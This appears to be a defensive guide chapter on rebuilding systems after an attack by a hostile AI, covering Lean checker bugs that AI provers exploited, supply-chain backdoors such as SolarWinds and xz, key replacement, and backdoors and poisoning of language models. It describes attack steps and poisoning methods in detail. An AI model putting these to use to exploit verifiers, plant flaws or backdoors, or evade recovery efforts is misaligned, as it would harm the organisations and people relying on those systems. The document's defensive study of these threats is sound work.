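AI provers have already exploited flaws in proof software without anyone intending sabotage. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in an older version of Lean. The bug let a proof step report success even though the core checker had never accepted the theorem.

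In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a series of deeper flaws in Lean:

- On 22 July the developers fixed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect the recommended procedure for suspect proofs, according to Lean (2026).
- On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean (2026) confirms that the flaw behind it could defeat the recommended procedure.
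- In August the developers fixed another flaw that could do the same unless the user added an outside checker, according to Lean (2026).
- In September they fixed three flaws that OpenAI's internal models had found. Lean (2026) reports that nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the false proof from one of them.

Kumar's false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, through an unrelated bug. Lean's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, argues that independent checking still works because the attack needed two separate bugs. But an AI able to find one such bug may well find two. Defenders should use at least three checkers with separate origins, and preferably prove the most important theorems in a second proof assistant.

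A copy of Lean in a recovery kit from 2025 lacks these fixes, so staff have to bring them in and review them like any other newer source code.

Proving the checker correct helps if the proof covers everything the checker does. In an early version of Philipp's SAT checker, someone could swap two exit commands so that the program printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the altered program still passed its own verification. Philipp later extended the proof to cover those commands. He also found flaws in three existing proof checkers, one of which accepted a final step that gave no reasons.

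### Errors outside the proof

A proof about a program does not cover the software that runs it unless somebody includes that software. The blog kirancodes.me describes tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. A 156-byte file could make Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, write past the end of its memory. Another file could make the program's archive reader fail, because that part had no specification ruling out such a failure. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an exploit of a different runtime flaw, in a function that cuts up text, that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct.

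Most proofs also don't cover hardware. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that a safety proof is about a model of execution. seL4's proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the processor and that it follows that model. They also assume that no other device misuses direct memory access, which lets equipment such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. An implant in such a card could overwrite the proved kernel. Defenders should leave these cards out of their most important machines, or restrict the cards' memory access with a separate hardware unit, which they would then have to trust.

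seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover timing. A program that has no permission to read a key might still learn something about it by measuring how long other operations take. Defenders can avoid most of this risk by giving the programs that hold keys a computer of their own, with no suspect software on it.

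## Letting outside software and old data back in

A hospital that has rebuilt its computers still needs its prescribing software and its patients' records, and both have to come from outside the clean environment. Either can contaminate that environment again. An installed program can do anything its permissions allow, and a document can run code by exploiting a flaw in the program that opens it. A false record can cause harm even when the software works correctly, because the software will print the wrong dose if the record contains it.

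### How SUNSPOT changed SolarWinds' software

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that many large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders were in the company's own network by January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). They made a trial run in October 2019. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, by one of the security companies that investigated, describes the program they then used on a build server:

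1. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether Microsoft's build tool, MsBuild, was running.
2. If so, it read the tool's instructions from memory to find out whether the job was Orion.
3. It computed the hash of one Orion source file and went no further unless the file was the exact version the intruders had prepared for. A mismatch might have made the build fail, and developers would have investigated.
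4. It set the original file aside and replaced it with a version that contained a backdoor, later called SUNBURST.
5. When MsBuild finished, it put the original back.

The added code also switched off compiler warnings about itself. The source repository never changed, so reviewing it could not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the finished update as usual. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds, but not what had happened on the build server.

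SolarWinds released the affected updates between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them, but the intruders hacked fewer than 100 through the SUNBURST backdoor, according to the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. The company based that estimate on a sample of network records. SecurityWeek reports a similar count from the US government of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. SUNBURST waited about two weeks after installation before it sent the intruders information about the network, and they pursued only the most valuable targets. They also used forged logins, so removing the update did not necessarily shut them out.

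FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own systems. In November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes, and learned that the employee hadn't done it. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes how more than 100 people exhausted nearly every other lead before they took apart the Orion software. They had to examine over 4,000 executable files, which they converted back into millions of lines of code, according to WGBH's *how a cybersecurity firm uncovered the massive computer hack* (2020). Few organisations could do this, and FireEye did it only because the earliest signs of the break-in were on its Orion server. A recovery team couldn't examine every program it wants to admit this closely.

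By May 2021 SolarWinds was building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. SolarWinds' *setting the new standard in secure software development* describes a later system that creates a new machine for each task and then destroys it. One environment does the normal build, another checks it without an internet connection, and a third scans the product. The company also made its builds reproducible. An intruder would now have to make the same change in each build, although comparing builds cannot reveal a backdoor in the source code they share.

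### Where the malicious code was in xz and Shai-Hulud

Linux distributions received the xz backdoor in source code from the project itself. xz is a compression tool, and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Someone using the name Jia Tan had a first contribution accepted in February 2022, was publishing releases by that December, and added the first part of the backdoor in January 2024, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025).

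Jia Tan hid the backdoor's machine code in the public repository, inside two files that looked like test samples for the decompressor. The script that unpacked it was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that distributions download. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that Jia Tan set up the repository to leave this script out. The library built from these archives could then interfere with sshd, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers.

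Andres Freund, who notes that he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine had slowed from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the unpacking script. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes another defence, running each phase of a build in a sandbox that contains only the files it needs. The compiler does not need the test files, so the script would have had nothing to unpack.

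Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. It steals a developer's credentials, adds itself to every package the developer can publish, and releases new versions. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that it had infected more than 500 packages. In May 2026 the attackers used one account to publish 637 malicious versions in 22 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026).

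Later versions got past stronger checks. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes an attack on TanStack, a family of web-development packages. The attackers planted code in temporary files that the project's build system reused. Eight hours later, the project's normal release process ran that code, so the infected packages had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. In August 2026, another variant, CHAINDROP, reached over 430 packages. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the attackers put the malicious files into the main branch of the source repository, and the releases again had valid provenance.

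| Attack | Where the malicious code was | What it passed | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A source file on the build server, during the build | Source review and the company's signature | A second build on a separate server |
| xz, 2024 | Test files in the repository, and a script in the release archive | The project's signature, and rebuilding from the same archive | Comparing the archive with the repository, or hiding the test files from the build |
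| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Published packages | npm's check of the publisher's credentials | Comparing each package with its source |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The build system's temporary files, then published packages | Provenance | A fresh build without the stored files |
| CHAINDROP, August 2026 | The source repository | Provenance, and comparison with the repository | Reading the changes since the last known-good version |

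Scanning alone would be a poor substitute for these checks. In September 2026 four npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud variant that researchers had already documented got past npm's scanner, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

### When the source code itself is suspect

The files that CHAINDROP added to the source were easy to spot, but a careful intruder would plant a flaw that looks like a mistake. Suppose a program stores 64 items, numbered 0 to 63, but accepts any item number up to 64. Anyone who writes to item 64 overwrites whatever is next in memory. Honest programmers often make this mistake, so a reviewer who finds it cannot tell whether somebody planted it. The reviewer should fix it either way, and judge the code by what it allows, not by its author's apparent motives. On public mailing lists, for example, Jia Tan discussed "fixes" for errors that the backdoor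 had caused, and looked like any other helpful volunteer.

AI-written code makes this problem larger. Google and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI writes much of their code, though these are the companies' own figures. A hostile AI that had been used to write code could, hypothetically, have planted flaws in widely used software without breaking into anything. Investigators would then have no break-in date to work from, so defenders would have to set the cut-off before the model, or any model it could have influenced, began contributing code.

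A different AI can help with the review. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers compiled a clean and a backdoored version of xz and had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarise the differences. GPT-5 judged the change malicious from either model's summary. GPT-5 mini judged it benign from its own summary, although it ranked the relevant functions among the five most sensitive of 79. The backdoor had been public for over a year and the models may have learned about it in training, so the result is weak evidence that they would find a new one.

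Two groups that review the same code separately can also estimate how many flaws both have missed. If one group finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Planted flaws are likely to be harder to find than average, so the true number is probably higher.

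### Rules for admitting software

The safest version to admit is usually the newest one from before the cut-off date. CISA applied a similar rule in 2025, when it told organisations to use npm releases from before 16 September. The xz case shows that defenders can easily choose too late a date. Debian first went back to version 5.4.5, which came out after Jia Tan had begun publishing releases. A cautious team would choose a version from before February 2022 and check it against a hash recorded when that version was released. Liguori (2024) warned in *Re*, on the day of the disclosure, that whoever held the project's signing key could have altered older archives too. The team can then add later security fixes one at a time, after reading each.

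A waiting period is a weaker rule. An outside researcher noticed the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*, so waiting even a day to install would have protected people. But the xz backdoor was in public releases for 34 days before Freund reported it, and SUNBURST went unreported for more than eight months. Attackers can also delay part of an attack. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a worm whose second stage starts two to four days after the first. Waiting also relies on other people to install and examine the software, and after a widespread attack everyone may be waiting.

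Defenders should also admit fewer packages. sshd depended on xz only because Debian and several other distributions had modified sshd to report its status to another system program. If each package has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of containing an implant, a system with 500 packages has about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one. With 50 packages, the chance is about 5 per cent.

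At least two groups with different employers, tools and AI models should review what remains, and any one of them should be able to block it. Even so, if two groups each have an independent 60 per cent chance of finding any given planted flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 84 per cent. If there are ten planted flaws, the chance that the groups find them all is only about 17 per cent.

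Staff should therefore confine the software they admit. They should build it without network access, turn off commands that packages run during installation, and give the finished program its own virtual machine with only the connections it needs. SolarWinds reports that SUNBURST could do nothing on servers without internet access because it could not reach its operators. Confinement helps less when a program's normal function is dangerous, such as opening circuit breakers.

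*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes watching a program in an isolated test environment before admitting it. This is worth doing but cannot replace these rules, because the xz backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and a week-long test of SUNBURST would have revealed no malicious behavior.

### Bringing back old records

Old data can carry hidden code that harms the program reading it, or it can be falsified and harm the people who rely on it. Retyping a printed record on a clean machine removes hidden code but does not correct a false bank balance.

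Some files that look like data contain instructions. CHAINDROP added settings files that made a popular code editor and an AI coding assistant run the worm when a developer opened an infected project, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). Staff should treat settings, templates and spreadsheets with macros as software. A list of authorised users contains no code, but one false entry could give an intruder an administrator's account, so staff should write a new list.

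For ordinary records, they can use this procedure:

1. Rank the records by what each restored function needs in the coming week, and leave the rest sealed. An electricity operator needs its relay settings, and the addresses of people on home ventilators, long before it needs five years of bills.
2. Open the old files on a throwaway machine, an isolated computer that never joins the clean environment. Export the records as plain text, one per line.
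3. Repeat the export on a second throwaway machine with unrelated software and compare the results, because a malicious file may have taken over the first.
4. Send the text to the clean environment over a one-way link.
5. Check every line there with a small parser, a program that splits text into its parts. It should accept only lines that match a written rule, such as an eight-digit meter number, a comma and a reading of up to six digits.
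6. Compare the values with outside evidence before anyone relies on them.

The parser in step 5 is the main defence against hidden code, and it is small enough to prove correct. The one-way link can be a serial cable with only the wire towards the clean machine connected. It prevents an implant from sending secrets back or exchanging messages with its operator, but it does not make incoming data safe. At 115,200 bits a second, a million records of 200 bytes would take a little under five hours. The receiver can't signal that a line is missing, so the sender should transmit everything twice, with a hash for each block.

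Doctors' notes and drawings do not fit a rule about digits. The throwaway machine can turn each page into a grid of black and white dots, which a very simple program can display. Staff will not be able to search the text in these images. A page at 150 dots per inch is about 270 kilobytes and would take 24 seconds to send. If staff send text instead, they should keep it away from any AI model that can run commands, since the text may contain instructions written for the model.

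A parser can't catch a relay setting changed from 400 amps to 4,000 if both values are permitted. Staff have to compare the setting with the engineer's paper records or the manufacturer's copy, or recalculate it. Banks can compare balances with customers' printed statements and other banks' records, though an AI may have altered several organisations' files so that they agree. A random sample will probably reveal widespread falsification, but it is almost useless against ten false records in a million or a few poisoned examples in a model's training data. Staff should therefore check every value that could kill someone if it were wrong, and sample the rest.

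Some values will have no outside evidence to support them. Staff can measure many of these again, for example by weighing a patient or reading a meter. They should mark the rest as unverified in the clean copy, so that a nurse who sees an old allergy record knows to ask the patient.

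## Issuing new keys and certificates

Computers recognise people and other machines by their keys. An AI that copied the old keys before defenders shut it out can log in to rebuilt machines that still accept them, even if the software is sound. Defenders therefore have to replace the keys as well as the computers.

### Certificate chains

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named owner, such as a website. The organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). When a browser connects to a hospital's website, it checks a chain:

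1. The website sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange.
2. The browser checks the CA's signature on that certificate, using the public key in a second certificate, called the intermediate.
3. It checks the signature on the intermediate with the public key in a root certificate.
4. It looks for that root in a list that came with the browser or operating system. If the root is there, the browser accepts the chain.

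Browsers accept more than a hundred root certificates, and the holder of almost any of them can certify any website, so one careless certificate authority (CA) endangers the customers of all the others.

Many organisations also run an identity provider, a server that checks a person's password and issues a token. The token is a short signed message that other services accept as proof of who the person is.

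| Stolen key | What an intruder can do | What replacing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| CA's root key | Impersonate any website or server to every machine that accepts the root | Removing the root from those machines and reissuing every certificate beneath it |
| Software-signing key | Pass off altered software as the maker's own | Distributing a new public key, re-signing genuine software and rejecting old signatures |
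| Identity provider's key | Log in as any user, including administrators | Changing the key in every service that accepts the tokens, and ending all open sessions |

An intruder can sometimes get a false certificate without stealing a key. CAs usually check that applicants control a domain by asking them to put a particular file on its website, so anyone who can redirect the CA's traffic can pass the check. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports a case from the third quarter of 2026, based on an account from Curator, a company that sells network security. Attackers announced a false internet route to servers of the software company Softaculous, and the standard defence against false routes accepted it because of the way the address range was set up. The attackers then obtained a valid certificate for the company's domains and sent a malicious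 update to some of its customers. A recovery team's own CA should certify only machines that staff have handled, because an attacker's machine can also answer at the right address.

### Why new passwords are not enough

An identity provider checks a user's password before it issues a token. An intruder who has the provider's signing key can forge tokens directly, so changing passwords or requiring a code sent to a phone doesn't prevent this. OpenAI's agents forged administrator tokens for the package server this way.

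Even without the signing key, the intruder may have an open session, an automated program's key, or a second phone registered to somebody's account. A new password won't keep the intruder out if an employee types it on a machine with an implant or receives the reset link in a mailbox the intruder can read.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. An intruder got into its web servers on 17 June 2011 and in early July reached the servers that signed certificates. On 10 July the intruder created a certificate valid for all of Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed false certificates on 19 July and revoked the ones it found, but did not warn the public.

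From 4 August somebody used the Google certificate to intercept connections from Iran. The security company Fox-IT investigated and counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. An Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser exposed the interception in late August by reporting a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the genuine keys for Google's sites, so it flagged the certificate even though the chain was valid.

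Fox-IT identified 531 false DigiNotar certificates. It also found serial numbers that matched no known certificate, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Nobody could therefore compile a complete list of certificates to revoke, so browser makers removed DigiNotar's root instead.

The government first said that its certificates were safe because they belonged to a separate chain, and browser makers initially kept trusting them. Fox-IT then found that the intruder also had access to the servers behind that chain. On 3 September the government withdrew its support for DigiNotar and took over running the company. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the update that blocked DigiNotar by a week in the Netherlands, while agencies installed certificates from other CAs. Dutch users remained exposed for that week because the government had no replacement ready. DigiNotar went bankrupt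 before the end of the month.

### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

The SUNBURST backdoor gave Russian intelligence a way into its victims' networks. In some of these networks, the intruders gained administrator access and copied the key that the identity provider used to sign SAML tokens. With that key, they could forge tokens and read employees' email in Microsoft's cloud. CISA found that they had targeted the mailboxes of IT and incident-response staff. They also added their own credentials to existing applications.

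On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off SolarWinds' Orion software. This closed the first way in but did nothing about forged tokens. In May 2021 the agency published eviction guidance for the networks with the deepest compromises. In outline, it told them to:

1. Agree on a way to communicate outside the compromised network, and work out which accounts and systems the intruder might control.
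2. Disconnect the network from the internet for three to five days.
3. Remove the intruder's footholds, and replace the token-signing key, passwords and application credentials.
4. Reset the password of the account that issues login tickets in a Windows network, and do it twice, because the network accepts tickets made under the current password and the previous one.
5. Reconnect, and watch for the intruder's return.

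Agencies had to disconnect because an intruder who keeps one administrator account can use it to steal each new key as it appears. Against a hostile AI, defenders should rebuild the identity servers in step 3 instead of searching them for footholds.

### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's signing key

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading government email, using tokens it had signed with one of Microsoft's keys. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let the key work for business and government email accounts too.

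The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June, in detailed logs that it paid extra for. By 3 July Microsoft had replaced the key and blocked tokens signed with it. The group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and taken about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing consumer keys by hand after one replacement caused a large outage. Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 the company had suggested that the key leaked through a crash report. It had found no crash report containing the key, but did not publicly correct its account until March 2024.

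Microsoft's customers could not fix the problem themselves, since only Microsoft could withdraw the key. After a wider attack, an organisation that uses a cloud company's login service would have to wait for that company to recover or set up its own login service. Even after Microsoft's repair, whoever took the first key might still have been able to take the next one in the same way.

### Making keys with dice

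A recovery team can start with a single root key for the clean environment and use it to certify everything else. The key has to be unpredictable even if a chip's random-number generator is rigged, so the team adds dice rolls. It can work like this, in a room without phones or cameras:

1. Write down numbers from the random-number generators of two unrelated machines.
2. Roll dice from several shops at least 100 times and write down the results.
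3. Type all the numbers into two unlike offline computers. Each computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole list and derives the private and public keys from it by the same published method.
4. Compare the two public keys. If they differ, one of the computers is faulty or dishonest.
5. Sign a test message on both and compare the signatures.
6. Split the private key, then burn the paper and wipe the computers.

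A fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of randomness per roll, so 100 rolls give 258 bits, slightly more than a 256-bit key needs. If a die lands on its most likely face a quarter of the time, the team should count only two bits per roll and roll it 128 times.

The machines have to supply their numbers before the team rolls the dice. Otherwise, a rigged machine could use the dice results to try many numbers until the hash had a pattern that suited its maker. For step 5, the team should choose a signature method, such as Ed25519, that always gives the same signature for the same message. Some other methods use a new random number each time, and a rigged chip could leak the private key through those numbers.

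### Splitting the root key

A key held by one person is easy to steal or lose. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley each invented in 1979, splits the key among several people so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 37 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The team picks a random number, say 25, and gives person x the remainder when 37 + 25x is divided by 97. The shares are 62, 87 and 15. The first two people can subtract 62 from 87 to get 25, then subtract 25 from 62 to get 37. One person alone has a point on a line but not its slope, so every secret from 0 to 96 remains equally likely. To require five people instead of two, the team picks four random numbers and uses a curve instead of a line.

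Requiring more shares to rebuild a key makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. If seven people hold shares, any five can rebuild the key, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving their share to the intruder, the intruder has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of getting the key. If each instead has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the key is about 2.6 per cent. A hostile AI could try to bribe or threaten all seven, which would make their failures less independent, so the holders should live in different places and work for different employers.

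### How the internet's root key works

The best public example of careful key-making is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC signs the answers, and resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can check those signatures through a chain that starts with the root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, manages the key through its IANA functions. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* describes how staff and outside representatives usually meet four times a year and use the root key to sign the shorter-lived keys for the next three months.

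IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the main protections:

- The private key stays in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. Activating the device takes three of seven officers, none of whom may be affiliated with ICANN, the IANA operator or Verisign, the company that runs the root zone.
- Staff encrypt the backup copies. The key that decrypts them is split among seven other outsiders, and recovering it takes five. Each of them must prove once a year that they still have their share.
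- Copies travel between sites in signed, tamper-evident bags, and nobody may use a new key until its copies are in storage at every site. If staff lose track of a copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised.

The officers' smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which staff print in the ceremony script. *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* (Foley, 2024) explains that the operators would rather have no PIN, because they rely on physical security. Relying on physical security is sensible against an AI, which may be able to guess a PIN but cannot open a safe without a person's help.

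The current root key, KSK-2024, dates from a ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, on 26 April 2024. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's logs, and a copy of its complete operating system with a SHA-256 hash. Outsiders can check almost everything except the inside of the security module, so they have to trust its maker. The dice method removes the need for that trust, but it briefly exposes the key to two ordinary computers and the people in the room.

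An earlier replacement, KSK-2023, never went into use. Its security module was going out of production, and staff could not transfer the key to another maker's device, according to Root.cz's *V neděli 11. října proběhne rotace klíče kořenové zóny, zkontrolujte resolvery* (2026). The new modules have a similar restriction, since staff can back them up only to a dedicated device from the same product line (ICANN, 2024). A recovery team should keep its key shares on paper so that it can load the key into any hardware it later trusts.

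Audits are weaker evidence than published records. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception, but DigiNotar had also passed its audits. Unmitigated Risk (2026) proposes that CAs produce verifiable evidence of what their systems did, instead of promises from the institution. If that evidence comes from a chip's attestation, a level 3 intruder could forge it.

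### The rollover of October 2026

Replacing the root key, known as a rollover, takes years because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives this timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes the new key beside the old one |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
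| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA marks the old key as revoked |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA removes the old key from the root zone |

The change went well. On 15 October 2026 ICANN announced that it had completed the switch as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints in user forums. An administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so email was stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key.

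Even though the first rollover of the DNS root zone's key-signing key (KSK) was planned, the operators could not tell which resolvers were ready. They postponed it from 2017 to 2018 because the signals that resolvers sent about their keys were unreliable. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes resolvers that reported keys that had never existed.

An emergency rollover would be harder. A resolver with automatic updates accepts a new key only after seeing it, signed with the old key, for at least 30 days. Hackaday points out that an attacker would therefore have to control the infrastructure for over a month to make resolvers trust a false key. But if an AI steals the old key, defenders can't safely use that key to introduce its replacement, because the AI could also use it to sign a key of its own. They would have to deliver the new key through software updates or by hand.

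A standby key avoids this. IANA published KSK-2024 for 21 months before using it, and plans standby periods of about two years in future, partly so that it can switch early if necessary. A recovery team should make two root keys at the start and store them in different places, on different hardware, with different people. If the team gives every machine both public keys, it can abandon a stolen key without asking anyone to trust a new one.

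### Enrolling people again

New keys are no use if defenders give one to an impostor. Telephone and video calls are poor evidence of identity. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Calling back on a known number would not help if the AI controlled the telephone exchange.

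Staff should enrol in person. A registrar checks each employee's identity document and looks for the name on a printed staff list from before the attack. Two colleagues who have already enrolled and have worked with the employee confirm the employee's identity. The employee then receives a physical login key prepared in the clean environment, and everybody signs a paper record. The first few people have no enrolled colleagues to confirm their identity, so the witnesses to the root-key ceremony should enrol them.

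If each enrolment takes 20 minutes, ten desks open eight hours a day can enrol 240 people daily, so an organisation with 6,000 employees needs 25 working days. Administrators and the staff of the functions being restored first should enrol before everyone else. People who cannot travel can wait for a registrar to visit.

Estonia had to renew keys on a larger scale in 2017, after researchers found that the chips in its identity cards generated weak keys. The government suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards in November, and holders could renew them online or at a service point. Online renewal was reasonable because nobody was known to have exploited the flaw, but it would not be safe once an AI might hold the old keys.

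Each employee should also get a printed sheet of one-time codes for urgent calls. The caller reads out the next code, and the person answering reads back the matching code. This shows that someone with the sheet is on the line, but an AI that controlled the line could still alter the rest of the conversation. Orders that could endanger people should be written on paper and delivered by messenger.

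### The order of replacement

A key made on a compromised machine is compromised, so a machine must be clean before anyone makes permanent keys on it. Suppose a hospital issues new passwords on Monday and rebuilds its login server on Thursday. An implant on the server can collect the passwords for three days, and the staff have to change them again. If the hospital also made a certificate authority (CA) key on that server before the rebuild and used it to certify 400 machines, it has to replace that key and all 400 certificates.

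Replacing credentials on the first day can still be worthwhile, because it slows an intruder who has only the old ones. Staff should label the new credentials temporary and set a date for replacing them. They should also record where they made each key and which machines have held it, so that they know which keys to replace if one of those machines later proves compromised.

Once the clean machines, root keys and first administrators are in place, the remaining steps are:

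1. Publish the fingerprint of each root key, which is the hash of its public half. A SHA-256 fingerprint has 64 hexadecimal digits, so a newspaper can print it and a radio announcer can read it in about a minute. An AI might fake a broadcast or a website, so people should compare at least two sources, one of them on paper.
2. Install the new roots on each clean machine and delete the old ones.
3. Re-sign software that has passed the rules for admission. A valid old signature is not enough.
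4. Revoke the old keys and tell outside organisations to reject them.

Deleting the old root is more reliable than publishing a list of revoked certificates. Many browsers accept a certificate when they cannot reach the server to check whether it has been revoked, so an AI that controls the network can get around revocation by blocking that check.

### Devices that cannot accept a new root

Some televisions, payment terminals and industrial controllers store their root keys in firmware that their makers no longer update. They will reject genuine servers that use the new root and keep accepting anything the thief signs with the old one.

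A CA can sometimes keep old devices working by having the holder of an older root sign its new one. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates, did this for old Android phones. But the method is only secure if the older root's private key hasn't been stolen.

A technician may be able to rewrite a device's firmware through a cable. Otherwise, defenders can put a small clean computer in front of the device. This gateway checks the new certificates and passes approved messages to the device over a short cable, which is the device's only connection. The gateway cannot remove an implant inside the device, and anyone who can reach the cable can bypass the gateway. Defenders have to replace devices that need to connect directly to other networks.

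### Messages recorded before the change

New keys do not protect messages that the AI has already recorded. Most modern web connections use a temporary key for each session and then delete it, so stealing a website's long-term key does not unlock earlier recordings. Encrypted email usually lacks this protection, so a single stolen key may unlock years of messages. An implant on the sender's or receiver's computer would have captured the text in either case.

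Defenders should assume that the AI has read everything sent through compromised machines, and change whatever it could still use, such as door codes, bank instructions and the recovery plan. They cannot change a diagnosis or a home address, so they should tell the people affected that the AI may have read it.

The AI could also resend a message it recorded earlier. A signed order to open a circuit breaker will still have a valid signature a year later, and the equipment may obey it a second time. Rejecting the old key prevents the equipment from obeying orders signed with it. Each new order should include a serial number and an expiry time, and the equipment should refuse any order that has expired or whose number it has already received.

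## Whether machine-learning models and datasets can be reused

Electricity companies forecast demand with machine-learning models, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and programmers use language models to write code. A model consists of its weights, often billions of numbers, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in many small steps until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples.

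Defenders can treat the program that runs a model like any other software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model file, so that loading the model runs the code. To avoid this, staff can extract the weights as a plain table of numbers on a throwaway machine, then load the table with software they have rebuilt.

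The weights themselves are harder to check. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed them since the hash was recorded, but they may already have been harmful by then. Defenders can review a suspect program's source code and compile it again. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training data, training program and random starting values, but reading all of these would not reveal how the model would respond to every input. The model could still have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

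### How an AI could alter a model

An AI with access to stored weights could edit them directly or fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on examples of its own. Either would change the file, so its hash would no longer match one recorded before the attack. This check would miss earlier interference, during training or in the data, because the recorded hash would be that of the already compromised model.

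Most language models learn from the public web, where anyone can post documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, which contained 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

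Souly and colleagues' backdoor produced gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether it survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole process. The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program.

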